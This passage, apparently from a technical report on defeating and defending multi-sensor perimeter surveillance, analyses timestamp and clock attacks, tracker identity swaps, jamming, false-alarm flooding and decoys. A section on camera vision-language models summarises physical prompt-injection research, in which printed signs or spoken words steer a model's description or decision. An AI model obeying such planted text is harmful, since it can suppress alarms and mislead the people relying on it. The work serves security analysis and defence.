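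In a driving simulator, the researchers also resent old LiDAR scans with new timestamps. The simulated car hit an oncoming truck it had failed to detect, and in another run it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The researchers did not test the attack on a real vehicle, and they acknowledge the attacker would need detailed knowledge of the system. At a guarded site, the equivalent would be to resend a recording of empty ground, but someone with enough access to the site's network to do that could also do simpler things, such as switching off the alarm.

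Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector to recognise when a picture and a scan do not match. Given a randomly chosen attacked sample and a randomly chosen normal one, it would rate the attacked sample as more suspicious 97 to 99 per cent of the time for steady delays, and 88 to 92 per cent of the time for random delays.

An attacker can also shift a clock without controlling any of the devices. A device sets its clock by exchanging messages with a time server. It can measure how long the round trip takes but not each direction separately, so it assumes that the two are equal. If messages take $d_1$ to reach the device and $d_2$ to return, the clock ends up wrong by

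$$\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

Delaying the messages in one direction by one second would shift the clock by half a second, although some software may reject such a long delay. Encryption does not help, because the attacker only has to delay the messages. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Barreto and colleagues showed that the attack works on any protocol that synchronises clocks by exchanging messages, and that the protocol cannot detect it. *PTPsec* (2024) proposes sending timing messages around several routes and looking for loops whose two directions take different times. This needs spare network paths, which a camera at the end of a single cable does not have.

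### Calibration errors

Fusion software also needs to know which part of one sensor's view corresponds to which part of another's. Engineers work this out by calibration. As *An Efficient Probabilistic Solution to Mapping Errors in LiDAR-Camera Fusion* (2023) explains, the software first converts each LiDAR point into the camera's coordinates and then into a position in the picture:

$$s\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}=K\,[R\mid t]\begin{bmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

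Here $(X,Y,Z)$ is the point the LiDAR measured and $(u,v)$ is the matching pixel. $R$ and $t$ give the LiDAR's rotation and position relative to the camera, $K$ describes the camera's lens and image sensor, and $s$ is the point's distance in front of the camera.

A small error in a sensor's rotation matters more the farther away the intruder is. If one sensor turns by 1 degree, the two views of a person differ by 17 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and by 87 centimetres at 50 metres. A test near the pole might therefore show nothing wrong, even though the system can no longer match the two views at the far end of its zone. By contrast, an error of 5 centimetres in a sensor's position causes a mismatch of about 5 centimetres at any distance.

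*Weakly Aligned Cross-Modal Learning for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2019) tested how misalignment affects a mid-fusion detector that used visible and thermal cameras, by keeping the thermal image still and shifting the visible one by a few pixels. Without a shift, the detector's miss rate was 15.2 per cent, averaged over several settings for false alarms. *Weakly Aligned Feature Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2022) reports that the worst shift, six pixels sideways and six vertically, raised the miss rate to 25.1 per cent. This is a small shift in an image 640 pixels wide, and it weakened the detector without disabling it. The same shift would be much more serious for a distant person, who may be only a few pixels wide.

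Part of the remedy is to estimate a person's position separately in each picture instead of assuming that one box fits both. *Multi-Modal Pedestrian Detection with Large Misalignment* (2021) describes a detector that does this. At a strict overlap threshold of 0.7, the detector had a lower miss rate than the methods it was compared with for every sideways shift up to 20 pixels.

A miscalibrated sensor can also put a correctly detected object in the wrong place. *FlowCalib* (2026) compared turning a vehicle's LiDAR with turning its camera the other way, which creates the same mismatch between the two. Turning the LiDAR caused most of the loss in detection performance, while turning the camera caused very little. As with the delays, the effect seems to depend on which sensor determines the object's position, not just on whether the two agree. At a guarded site, a position error could send guards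 or a steerable camera to the wrong stretch of fence. Bad calibration can also make one object appear twice in the fused data, according to *LiDAR-Camera Calibration using 3D-3D Point correspondences* (2017).

None of these experiments involved an attacker. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) lists sensor drift and temperature changes among the ordinary causes of miscalibration. At a guarded site, someone could also push a camera slightly out of position, or an insider could edit the stored calibration.

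Software can check for calibration errors, but not perfectly. The method in *Cal or No Cal?* was trained only on errors in the sensors' relative positions. It also detected many errors in the camera's own settings, but missed some. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) examines whether software can safely correct calibration errors by itself. It reports a negative result for an extension that used the corrections repeatedly to estimate a vehicle's movement. Attackers could also target automatic correction itself, because a false correction could misalign sensors that nobody has touched.

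### Triggers and diversions

In a cued system, the first sensor limits what all the others can detect. Suppose a buried seismic sensor detects 90 per cent of intruders, and the camera it aims recognises 90 per cent of the people who appear in its view. Together they detect 81 per cent. A perfect camera would raise this only to 90 per cent. If intruders walk softly enough to reduce the seismic sensor's detection rate to 30 per cent, the pair detects only 27 per cent. The camera may also have no recording of the intruders the seismic sensor missed, so the site cannot find out about them afterwards.

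To save power, many battery-powered cameras sleep until a PIR sensor wakes them, so they miss anyone the sensor misses. If the PIR sensor fails to react to a person on a hot afternoon, the camera stays asleep, even though it could easily have recognised the person in daylight.

Researchers seem to have published very little on attacks against cued or wake-up sensing. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that a detector may trigger recording or an alert, so a missed detection can suppress the alarm. The experiments with patches and clothing gave the detector pictures of every scene, but a camera waiting for a trigger takes none. The success rates in those experiments therefore do not include intruders who avoid the trigger and so need no disguise.

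An attacker can also trigger the first sensor on purpose to occupy a steerable camera. Suppose alarms arrive at random, each one occupies the camera for a minute, and the software ignores new alarms during that time. If an average of $a$ alarms arrive per minute, the chance that the camera is busy when a new one comes in is

$$\frac{a}{1+a}$$

With one alarm every ten minutes, this is about 9 per cent. On a windy night with one every two minutes, it is 33 per cent.

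An attacker with an accomplice can deliberately draw the camera away. If the accomplice sets off the sensor on the north side, the camera turns north and follows them, as designed, and another intruder can cross on the south side. If a seismic detection is enough to raise an alarm, the guards will still learn of the second crossing, though without a picture. If the system needs the camera to confirm the detection, they may not learn of the crossing at all. Fixed cameras that cover the whole fence, the standard arrangement at nuclear sites, avoid this problem.

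### Confusing a tracker

A tracker links detections over time, so an attack that hides somebody in only a few frames usually achieves little. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that an attack on the object detector has to succeed at least 98 per cent of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect the tracker, a rate few physical attacks come close to.

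An attacker can instead target the way the tracker links detections. In the most common design, the tracker predicts where each person's box will be in the next frame, usually by assuming that the person keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. It then pairs the predictions with the new detections so that the total distance is as small as possible. "Distance" usually means how little two boxes overlap, from 0 for identical boxes to 1 for boxes that do not touch.

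Suppose an attacker $a$ and another person $b$ are close together, and the tracker has predicted boxes $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ for them. The tracker swaps their identities if

$$d(a,\hat b)+d(b,\hat a)<d(a,\hat a)+d(b,\hat b)$$

For example, the attacker hurries up behind the other person and suddenly stops. The tracker predicted that the attacker would keep moving forward, so the attacker's predicted position falls on the other person. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.4 for the correct pairing and 0.2 and 0.2 for the swapped pairing, the tracker chooses the swapped pairing because its total is lower. It then follows the other person under the attacker's identity.

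The attack depends partly on chance, because it works only if the tracker's prediction of the other person's position is wrong. If that prediction were exact, the swapped pairing could never have a lower total distance, because this measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality. Small prediction errors are common, however, especially when one person partly hides the other from the camera.

Wang, Man and colleagues first tested the attack in a simulator with a fixed camera high above a pedestrian area. A computer used the tracker's design to calculate the attacker's path. The attack swapped the identities in all 100 runs against SORT, a simple tracker. The same paths worked 74 to 93 per cent of the time against five other trackers.

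They then filmed real people from a rooftop. The attacker walked without help from a computer and did not know which tracker would analyse the video. The table shows how often either person's identity passed to the other. The rates in brackets are for people whose paths crossed without an attack.

| Tracker | Similar clothing | Different clothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SORT | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
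| ByteTrack | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

Every attempt to fool StrongSORT on the rooftop failed, although the calculated paths had worked 84 per cent of the time in simulation. The simulation gave the trackers perfectly accurate bounding boxes, and no person can follow a calculated path exactly. StrongSORT also compares people's appearance and adjusts the weight it gives each detection. A site can therefore reduce this risk considerably by choosing a better tracker, though StrongSORT was the slowest of the six.

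Earlier attacks altered the video instead of using movement. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) calls itself the first study of attacks on this kind of pedestrian tracker. According to Wang, Man and colleagues, the attack edits the video to confuse the tracker when pedestrians' paths cross. They also describe an attack, which its designers demonstrated only digitally, in which an adversarial patch shifts the detected box opposite to the object's movement until the tracker loses the object. When the correct box returns, the tracker treats the object as a new one.

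A swapped identity does not usually prevent an alarm, because most intrusion systems react to any person in a forbidden area. It matters more once the system has identified a suspect. A steerable camera might follow an employee while the intruder walks away, or a loitering timer might restart when the tracker assigns a new identity. The attack also needs a second person nearby, and an intruder at a remote fence at night is often alone. Wang, Man and colleagues suggest adding LiDAR or more cameras so that the tracker can measure depth, but they did not test this. DejaVu shows that such a system would also need trustworthy clocks.

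### Jamming and shared power

If several sensors send their alarms over the same radio link, an attacker can silence all of them by jamming it. Suppose a site has $n$ sensors that each independently miss an intruder with probability $q$, and their shared link fails with probability $\ell$. The chance that no alarm gets through, even under an OR rule, is

$$\ell+(1-\ell)q^n$$

If four sensors each independently miss 10 per cent of intruders, all four miss only 0.01 per cent. If their shared link is down 1 per cent of the time, the system misses about 1.01 per cent, nearly all because of the link. A fifth sensor would make almost no difference. A jammer makes link failure nearly certain at the moment the attacker chooses. The same calculation applies to a shared power supply, recorder or network switch. Many cameras use one network cable for both power and data, so cutting it removes both.

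Burglars already use jamming, unlike most attacks on neural networks. Prosecutors in Massachusetts charged three men over thefts from five homes in June and July 2025. According to CBS News' *Thieves used hidden cameras, Wi-Fi jammers to target Massachusetts homeowners for break-ins*, the district attorney said the men watched the families with GPS trackers and hidden cameras and used Wi-Fi jammers to disable any security systems. Fortune (2024) reported that the same office had described Wi-Fi jammers in an earlier series of burglaries.

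Police in California arrested seven people after three incidents in May 2026. Fox LA's *High-tech burglary rings target SoCal homes* reports that officers found a Wi-Fi jammer with three of the suspects. In another of the incidents, a homeowner spotted an intruder on a security camera, which led to an arrest. The Los Angeles County sheriff recommended wired systems because jammers can easily disrupt wireless ones.

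These accounts come from police and prosecutors, who seldom say which devices failed or for how long. They are good evidence that burglars carry jammers but weak evidence of how often the jammers work. Near Pittsburgh, for example, police believed that thieves jammed doorbell cameras while breaking into cars. CBS News' *Vehicle break-ins across Pittsburgh area linked as suspects jam doorbell cameras* advises using a wired connection or a camera that also records to a memory card. The card may preserve the evidence, but the camera cannot send an alert while its link is down.

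A mobile-phone connection is a common backup, and criminals have tried to jam that too. The Business Journal (2024) reports a federal indictment that accuses 11 people of using mobile-phone jammers and blowtorches to rob cash machines in California, Oregon and Washington. *Signal Jammers Silence Store Alarms Ahead of Holidays, Security Experts Say*, an article in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, reports that investigators found such jammers after store alarms failed to sound. Two links protect a site better if they fail for different reasons, as a buried cable and a radio link do.

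Jamming works best when nobody notices that messages have stopped. If the control room expects regular messages from every sensor and treats a missing one as an alarm, jamming alerts the guards. They still will not know where the intruder is, and ordinary faults will cause some nuisance alarms.

### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

Hamas began its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, by defeating one of the world's most expensive surveillance systems. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* describes a barrier about 40 miles (64 kilometres) long that cost 1.1 billion dollars. It had radar, cameras, other sensors, remote-controlled weapons and an underground section to stop tunnels.

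Hamas attacked these sensors physically and did not need to deceive them. According to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, drones and snipers quickly disabled the remote-controlled surveillance systems and weapons, while rocket fire forced soldiers to take shelter. Thousands of fighters then broke through the fences or flew over them and met little resistance for hours, according to German public broadcaster DW's coverage of the Israeli military's inquiry. A drone that drops explosives can destroy both cameras and radar, even though they use different physics. The soldiers who watched the screens were also within range of the rockets.

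The military's inquiries found that some of these weaknesses existed before the attack. Israel National News reports that Hamas could see the location of the surveillance operations room at Nahal Oz, a base near the border, and had collected a lot of information about the room. Only three of the area's five surveillance balloons were working. Another Israel National News report on the investigation says that the military had considered an attack from the air unlikely, and that its chief of staff was still asking about tunnels after the assault had begun, though Hamas did not use any to cross.

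Equipment was only part of the failure. Lookouts had reported unusual movements near the border before the attack, but their division did not interpret these as preparations for one. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, concludes that many border sentries and junior analysts correctly warned of a large-scale attack. It blames civilian leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza, and military and intelligence leaders for failing to question their assumptions about Hamas. Sturdier cameras might have given the soldiers more time on the morning of the attack, but the earlier warnings came while the cameras were still working.

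## False alarms, decoys and the assessment of alarms

Lookouts on the Gaza border gave warnings that their superiors did not act on. An attacker can deliberately cause the same disbelief by setting off so many alarms that the people who receive them stop responding. This can happen even when the sensors work perfectly, and more sensitive sensors are easier to set off.

### Wearing out the people who respond

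Anderson describes the basic false-alarm attack in *Locks and Alarms*. On a stormy night, a thief sets off a gallery's alarm, leaves no trace, and hides nearby. The guards come out and find nothing. Half an hour later the thief sets off the alarm again, the guards don't bother to look, and he goes in. Anderson calls false alarms a denial-of-service attack on the response force, an attack that overloads a service until it stops working.

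The method suits sites without round-the-clock guards. According to Anderson, many police forces will not send a car to a site that has had too many false alarms, typically three to five in a year, until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the premises. An attacker could trigger that many false alarms weeks before the burglary.

Anderson also writes that radar operators perform worse once the false alarm rate exceeds about 15 per cent, and that most people who respond to intruder alarms work well above that level. He cites no study for the 15 per cent figure, but he gives better evidence from airports, where the US Transportation Security Administration hides test guns in luggage. Screeners miss about 20 per cent of threats when it tests them several times a shift, but 60 to 75 per cent when it tests them only once. If the same is true of guards, staged intrusions might keep them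 alert, but would also give them more alarms to assess.

A site may also respond to false alarms by making its sensors less sensitive, which helps the attacker for much longer than one night. Suppose gusts of wind produce readings that average 0, intruders produce readings that average 3, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. With the alarm threshold at 1.5, the sensor detects 93 per cent of intruders, and 7 per cent of gusts set it off. Raising the threshold to about 2.5 cuts the false alarms to a tenth, but the sensor then detects only 70 per cent of intruders. An attacker without access to the settings might cause this change by shaking the fence every few nights for a month.

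### How quickly a queue builds up

An operator who spends five minutes on each alarm can assess 12 an hour. If 60 arrive in an hour, 48 are still waiting at the end of it. In general, if $\lambda$ alarms arrive per hour and the operator can assess $\mu$, the backlog after $t$ hours and the wait for the newest alarm are

$$B=(\lambda-\mu)\,t, \qquad W=\frac{B}{\mu}$$

If the operator takes alarms in order, one that arrives at the end of an hour-long flood waits four hours. An alarm that arrives ten minutes into the flood already waits 40 minutes, which is longer than most intruders need.

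An operator who takes the newest alarm first still cannot keep up with a flood of alarms. If one alarm arrives every minute and each takes five minutes to assess, the operator reaches only one in five. If the sensors detect 90 per cent of intruders and the operator correctly identifies 90 per cent of those, the flood lowers the probability of detection from 81 per cent to about 16 per cent. Spending only one minute on each alarm would let the operator assess them all, but with less time to tell a crawling person from a fox.

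The attacker does not even have to exceed the operator's capacity. If alarms arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, the average time from an alarm to the end of its assessment is

$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

The delay is 10 minutes with six alarms an hour and 30 minutes with ten. A control room could easily blame the four extra alarms on the weather.

Attackers can overload other parts of the response too. Anderson mentions setting off alarms in other buildings on the same street, and suggests that a future attack might trigger several thousand alarms that one company monitors. A fire can also be a distraction. In one of his scenarios, smoke sets off the fire alarm, which makes the burglar alarm ignore its PIR sensors. Even if the burglar alarm still used those sensors, the dispatcher would be busy getting fire engines to the building.

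### Triggering one sensor or several

The decision rule determines how much work a flood takes. Under an OR rule, shaking the fence once a minute produces 60 alarms an hour, whatever the cameras record. An AND rule produces far fewer. Suppose an attacker triggers the fence sensor 30 times an hour and the video software 30 times an hour, at unrelated moments, and the system accepts detections up to 3 seconds apart. The expected number of alarms per hour is

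$$30\times30\times\frac{2\times3}{3600}=1.5$$

The same effort would produce 60 alarms under an OR rule. An attacker who triggers both sensors together can raise the 1.5 to 30, but needs something that both sensors will register as an intruder. The false pedestrians that Bhupathiraju and colleagues created with heat would not be enough on their own, because they appear only in the thermal image.

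An accomplice is the most convincing decoy for a human intruder, because a person walking up to the fence is warm, visible and audible. The accomplice may not be breaking any law, but guards can question them and keep video of them, so an object is safer for the attacker if it can deceive the same sensors.

### Decoys in Ukraine

RAND left decoys out of its study. Most of the recent public evidence on them comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides build false targets to make the other waste time and weapons.

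Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones* relays a Washington Post report about wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. A senior Ukrainian official said the copies drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) reports that the steel company Metinvest has supplied more than 250 mock-ups of radars and artillery. Much of this comes from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have reason to advertise success, but video confirms several Russian attacks on dummy air defence systems, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine's Air Defense Decoys Keep Getting Better*.

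In *False Targets, Real Survivability*, published by the Modern War Institute, US Army officers Alexander and Burlison explain why such decoys work. Ukraine's copies of the Patriot air defence system are made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. They only have to look real in low-resolution video from cheap drones, because jamming and air defences keep better cameras away. A team stays near each decoy, moves it around and tends to it after a strike, so it also behaves like a real system. Even if analysts later notice that the missiles are wooden, the decoy has already delayed their search for the real system.

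The officers note that Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. They take this as evidence that the decoys succeed, but it is weak because armies exaggerate their successes even when decoys haven't fooled them.

Some decoys copy several signatures at once. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* describes modern decoys that imitate the visual, thermal, radar and electronic signatures of real weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) says that nobody had confirmed the use of Western-made decoys in Ukraine by March 2024. A later Euromaidan Press article, citing Forbes, says the decoy tanks in use range from canvas on a wooden frame to inflatable models that imitate heat and radar returns.

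The evidence that decoys imitate heat is more specific than the evidence that they imitate radar signals. A manufacturer told Forces News that his inflatable vehicles contain a heat source. For radar, a decoy may have to reflect radio waves as a real vehicle does, or transmit them as a real radar station does. United24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* reports that engineers are still exploring false transmissions.

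These accounts are about deceiving people, such as the Russian drone operators in a Telegraph report that the NZ Herald carried. None gives a deception rate for automated recognition. Alexander and Burlison argue that weapons with automatic recognition increase the need for affordable, reasonably realistic decoys, but they cite no test. An object detector trained on pictures of real launchers would probably identify a good copy as a launcher, since the copy has the features it was trained to detect. Software that also checked temperature might reject a cold copy.

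Russia's use of decoy drones to overload air defences is the closest military parallel to flooding a control room with false alarms. Espreso cites an analysis describing cheap drones that can imitate the sound, appearance, heat or radar signature of more dangerous ones.

It is harder to fool an operator with a decoy intruder at a guarded fence than to fool a drone's operator with a wooden launcher. Launchers spend much of their time parked, but intruders move, and a dummy that stands still produces no speed for a radar to measure and no footsteps for a seismic sensor to detect. The site's cameras also view the decoy from much closer than a drone views a launcher. But a decoy that fools the operator for only five minutes still takes up the time for one assessment.

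### Cameras that describe what they see

Software can assess alarms faster than a person. A vision-language model generates text from images and a written instruction, so it can describe each clip and assess whether the event matters. Home-security companies already sell this. Wyze introduced written descriptions in early 2025, and Amazon's Ring and Blink also offer them.

The descriptions can be wrong even without an attacker. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, collects examples from customers. A Wyze camera in Houston repeatedly reported a car's brake lights as a fire at the neighbour's house, and once reported a reflection in the window as a tornado. A Ring camera reported a raccoon as a bear. A Blink camera described its owner, who was sweeping in brown clothes, as a brown bear, and reported her niece's reflection as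 somebody at the door. When another Blink customer stared into his camera in a horror-film clown mask, the alert described only a person standing on the porch and looking around. This was accurate but omitted the mask, which a guard would want to know about.

Wyze and Ring replied that the descriptions are usually accurate or only occasionally imprecise, and that they improve with customers' feedback. Anecdotes do not show how often the errors happen. In *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), Wyze's own researchers tested 32 models on 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 clips from home cameras. Nearly half of the questions were about night-time footage. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

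| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Muse-Glimmer-30B (best open-weight model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise what kind of person, animal or object appears | 78.5% | 72.8% | 55.3% |
| Count people or objects | 66.1% | 61.6% | 46.5% |
| Put events in order | 65.7% | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Infer what the person or animal intends | 87.2% | 84.5% | 48.1% |
| Recommend a response | 89.5% | 86.5% | 55.0% |
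| All ten tasks | 81.2% | 76.6% | 57.9% |

If two people climb over a fence, an operator who reads that only one did may stop looking for the second. Even the best model got a third of the counting questions wrong.

These figures are not the error rates of a working alarm. Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues chose difficult clips and wrote wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. They gave the models only one small frame per second and as little time to reason as each model allowed, so better settings might raise the scores. But GPT-6 Astra and another of the four best models helped draft the questions, which may have favoured them, although people checked the facts. The researchers gave the models no sound and reported no human score for comparison.

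### Text that steers the model

An attacker can also try to cause errors by placing text where a camera will see it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, traces the idea to an experiment by Goh and colleagues, in which a handwritten label on an object made an image model classify the object as whatever the label said. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 26 per cent when the pictures contained misleading text. When the text contains an instruction, researchers call the attack prompt injection.

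The damage that misleading text can do to an alarm system depends on what the model controls. If every motion alert reaches the owner and the model only adds a description, the text can only make that description wrong. If the model filters the alerts, the same text could suppress the alarm.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested printed instructions as an attack on a ground vehicle that a model steered using camera images. The attacker knows little more than the model's name and can't see the user's question. The researchers chose wording that models read reliably and placed it where a model's attention was likely to fall. The attack succeeded in 80 to 98 per cent of tests, depending on which of six models drove the vehicle.

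The text worked 81 to 99 per cent of the time at 1 metre, but only 5 to 36 per cent at 5 metres. At an angle of 60 degrees the rate fell to between 3 and 31 per cent, although the paper calls the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint. In simulation, the attack rarely worked when the object carrying the text filled only 3 per cent of the picture. If a fixed camera's picture covers 20 metres of fence and about 11 metres of height, 3 per cent of it is nearly 7 square metres, which would be a very conspicuous sign. An intruder close to the camera would need a much smaller sign, and newer models may read smaller print.

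Ling and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the target word appeared in the model's answer. That is reasonable for a vehicle that chooses between commands such as "stop" and "turn left". But by the same rule, a camera that correctly reported a person holding a sign with that word on it would count as fooled.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a similar attack, called CHAI, developed by a team at the university. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, lists tests on drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, the last of which is the closest to surveillance. The Decoder reports a success rate above 87 per cent on a robot vehicle. The model detected the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but a printed sign still led it to treat driving on as safe. Signs in Chinese and Spanish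 also worked, so a guard who reads only English might not understand a sign's purpose.

None of these experiments tested a surveillance product, and no published test of one seems to exist. In one respect a security camera may be an easier target than a robot. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, assumes that the attacker knows the type of scene but not the question the user will ask. The attacker therefore looks for the text $\pi$ that works best on average over all the likely questions:

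$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q_s}\big[A\big(f(q,\,g(x;\pi))\big)\big]$$

Here $Q_s$ is the range of questions people might ask in scene $s$, $g(x;\pi)$ is the picture with the text in it, $f$ is the model, and $A$ measures whether the model's answer suits the attacker. A security camera's model probably receives nearly the same instruction for every clip, so $Q_s$ shrinks to roughly one question, which the attacker can guess.

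### Adding sound or heat

Giving the model a microphone as well as a camera might help it ignore a misleading sign, but it also lets the attacker use spoken words. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added false text, false speech or both to video recordings and asked models to identify what they saw or heard. The table gives the share of answers that matched the false label.

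| Model and question | Text only | Speech only | Both, same label | Text's label when speech names another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, about the picture | 50.3% | 24.3% | 83.1% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, about the sound | 46.2% | 34.9% | 83.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, about the picture | 2.6% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, about the sound | 12.2% | 6.7% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
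| Gemini 3.1 Pro, about the picture | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, about the sound | 2.6% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |

Text and speech together were much more effective against Qwen, the small model, than either alone. The two Gemini models resisted almost completely when the question was about the picture. The text-only tests kept the original sound, which did not stop Qwen from following the text. But the researchers did not compare these results with silent video, so they can't show whether genuine sound weakened the attack.

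The newer models did much worse on a second benchmark, where the questions were multiple-choice and the added words stated one of the wrong options as the answer. On-screen text led Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the attacker's option 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without an attack. The attacker has to know the question, which is another reason a camera's fixed instruction could be a weakness. Telling Qwen to ignore instructions in the video lowered the success rate of false speech only from 60.6 to 58.8 per cent, and retraining on attacked videos lowered it only to 52.0 per cent.

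Chen and Ghadiyaram edited recordings rather than placing signs or loudspeakers in a real scene, and they used no thermal data. Ordinary ink barely shows in a thermal picture, so a model given only thermal video would probably have no text to read. Whether a model given both thermal and ordinary video would rely on the thermal video is untested.

### What a second check costs

Security companies can counter much of this by having a second sensor or a person check each alarm before anybody responds. Anderson describes remote video as a common second line of defence against false alarms, and many police forces give priority to alarms that video has confirmed. An operator who watches the clip is also more likely to recognise the sign or the decoy than one who reads only a description.

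Suppose a second sensor rejects 90 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real ones. In the flood of 60 alarms an hour, only about six an hour reach the operator, who can assess them in an average of 10 minutes. The probability of detection is $0.9\times0.9\times0.9$, or 73 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for an operator who has no second sensor and takes the newest alarm first. On a quiet night, the second sensor lowers detection from 81 to 73 per cent. It improves detection whenever the operator would otherwise reach fewer than 90 per cent of the real alarms in time. An attacker who can make the second sensor accept decoys or reject a real intruder changes both figures.

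Checking also uses up time. The intruder has to get past fences, doors and walls, and the guards must arrive before that is finished:

$$t_{assess}+t_{respond}<t_{barriers}$$

If the barriers hold for 15 minutes after the alarm and the guards need 12 to arrive, three minutes are left for assessment. An operator who takes five is too slow even if no other alarms are waiting. The site can send the guards at once and assess the alarm while they travel, but then every false alarm sends them out, which makes it easier for an attacker to exhaust them.

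Video confirmation also needs light, power and somebody free to respond. In 2019, thieves robbing the Grünes Gewölbe museum in Dresden set a fire that disabled a nearby substation and cut power to the museum and the streetlights. The guards eventually saw the intruders on camera and called the police, who arrived too late.

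## Defences that tolerate or expose a corrupted sensor

A second sensor can help a system reject a false alarm, but an attacker may have corrupted that sensor too. Designers can combine the sensor readings so that a false one has limited effect, or look for evidence that a reading is false. Most of these defences work only while most of the sensors are correct.

### Fusing distances when one sensor may be wrong

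Suppose three sensors measure how far along a fence an intruder is, and each reports a range because no sensor is exact. The first reports 48–52 metres, the second 49–51 and the third 60–66. Averaging the midpoints gives about 54 metres, which lies outside all three ranges.

Marzullo (1990) proposed a better rule in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, a paper about industrial control tasks such as measuring the temperature in a chemical reactor. The designer first decides the maximum number, $f$, of the $n$ sensors that could be wrong at once. At least $n-f$ sensors are then right, so the true value must lie inside at least $n-f$ of the ranges. The rule finds the smallest and largest values that meet this condition and returns everything between them.

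If at most one of three sensors is faulty, the true distance must lie within at least two of the three ranges. Only distances from 49 to 51 metres do, so the rule returns that interval. The third sensor could report 600 metres without changing the result.

An attacker who controls one sensor can do a little more harm by staying close to the truth. If the third sensor reports 51–57 metres, its range overlaps the first sensor's between 51 and 52, and the result widens to 49–52. A very wide false range can do more harm. If two correct sensors report 46–50 and 50–54 and the corrupted one reports 0–100, the result is 46–54, twice as wide as either correct range. Adding a fourth sensor that correctly reports 48–52 would narrow the result to that range.

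Marzullo proved that a system can tolerate faults in fewer than half its sensors if it can recognise a range that is too wide to be genuine, so tolerating one fault takes three sensors. Otherwise, it can tolerate faults in fewer than a third, and tolerating one fault takes four sensors. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors and found that Marzullo's rule performed well when at most a third were faulty.

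### When an attacker deceives two of the three

The rule can fail badly if two sensors are wrong in the same way. Suppose the intruder is at 50 metres and the first sensor correctly reports 48–52, but an attacker has made the other two report 60–66 and 61–65. With $f=1$, the rule returns 61–65, and the guards go to the wrong place.

Marzullo also suggested treating a sensor as faulty if its range does not overlap the result. That test never rejects a correct sensor while the number of faults is within the limit, but here the faults exceed that limit and the test rejects the only correct sensor.

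Setting $f=2$ avoids the wrong answer, but the rule then returns 48–66 metres, and the attacker can widen this interval as far as they like by making the false reports more distant. Later methods designed for deliberate attacks also need a majority of sensors to be correct. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), for example, requires $N-2q\ge1$, where $q$ is the number of attacked sensors out of $N$.

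Marzullo assumed that sensors fail independently, so a designer choosing $f$ should count a visible and a thermal camera as a single sensor if one set of clothing can fool both. A site with those two cameras and a radar has three devices but cannot safely assume that at most one will be wrong.

The rule also requires sensors that measure the same quantity. A radar and a camera with known geometry can both estimate an intruder's position, but a PIR sensor cannot. For sensors with only yes-or-no outputs, the equivalent is a majority vote, such as the 2-of-3 rule.

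### Training a network to leave out one sensor

A fusion network has no fixed limit like Marzullo's $f$, but engineers can train it to give less weight to a sensor that conflicts with the others. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does this for networks with three inputs.

Each input first passes through its own feature extractor, which the researchers trained on ordinary data and then left unchanged. An additional "odd-one-out" network compares the three sets of features. It outputs four probabilities, one for each input being corrupted and one for none being corrupted. The fusion layer contains four small networks. Three of them each leave out one input, and the fourth uses all of them. The layer combines their results as

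$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\,e_i$$

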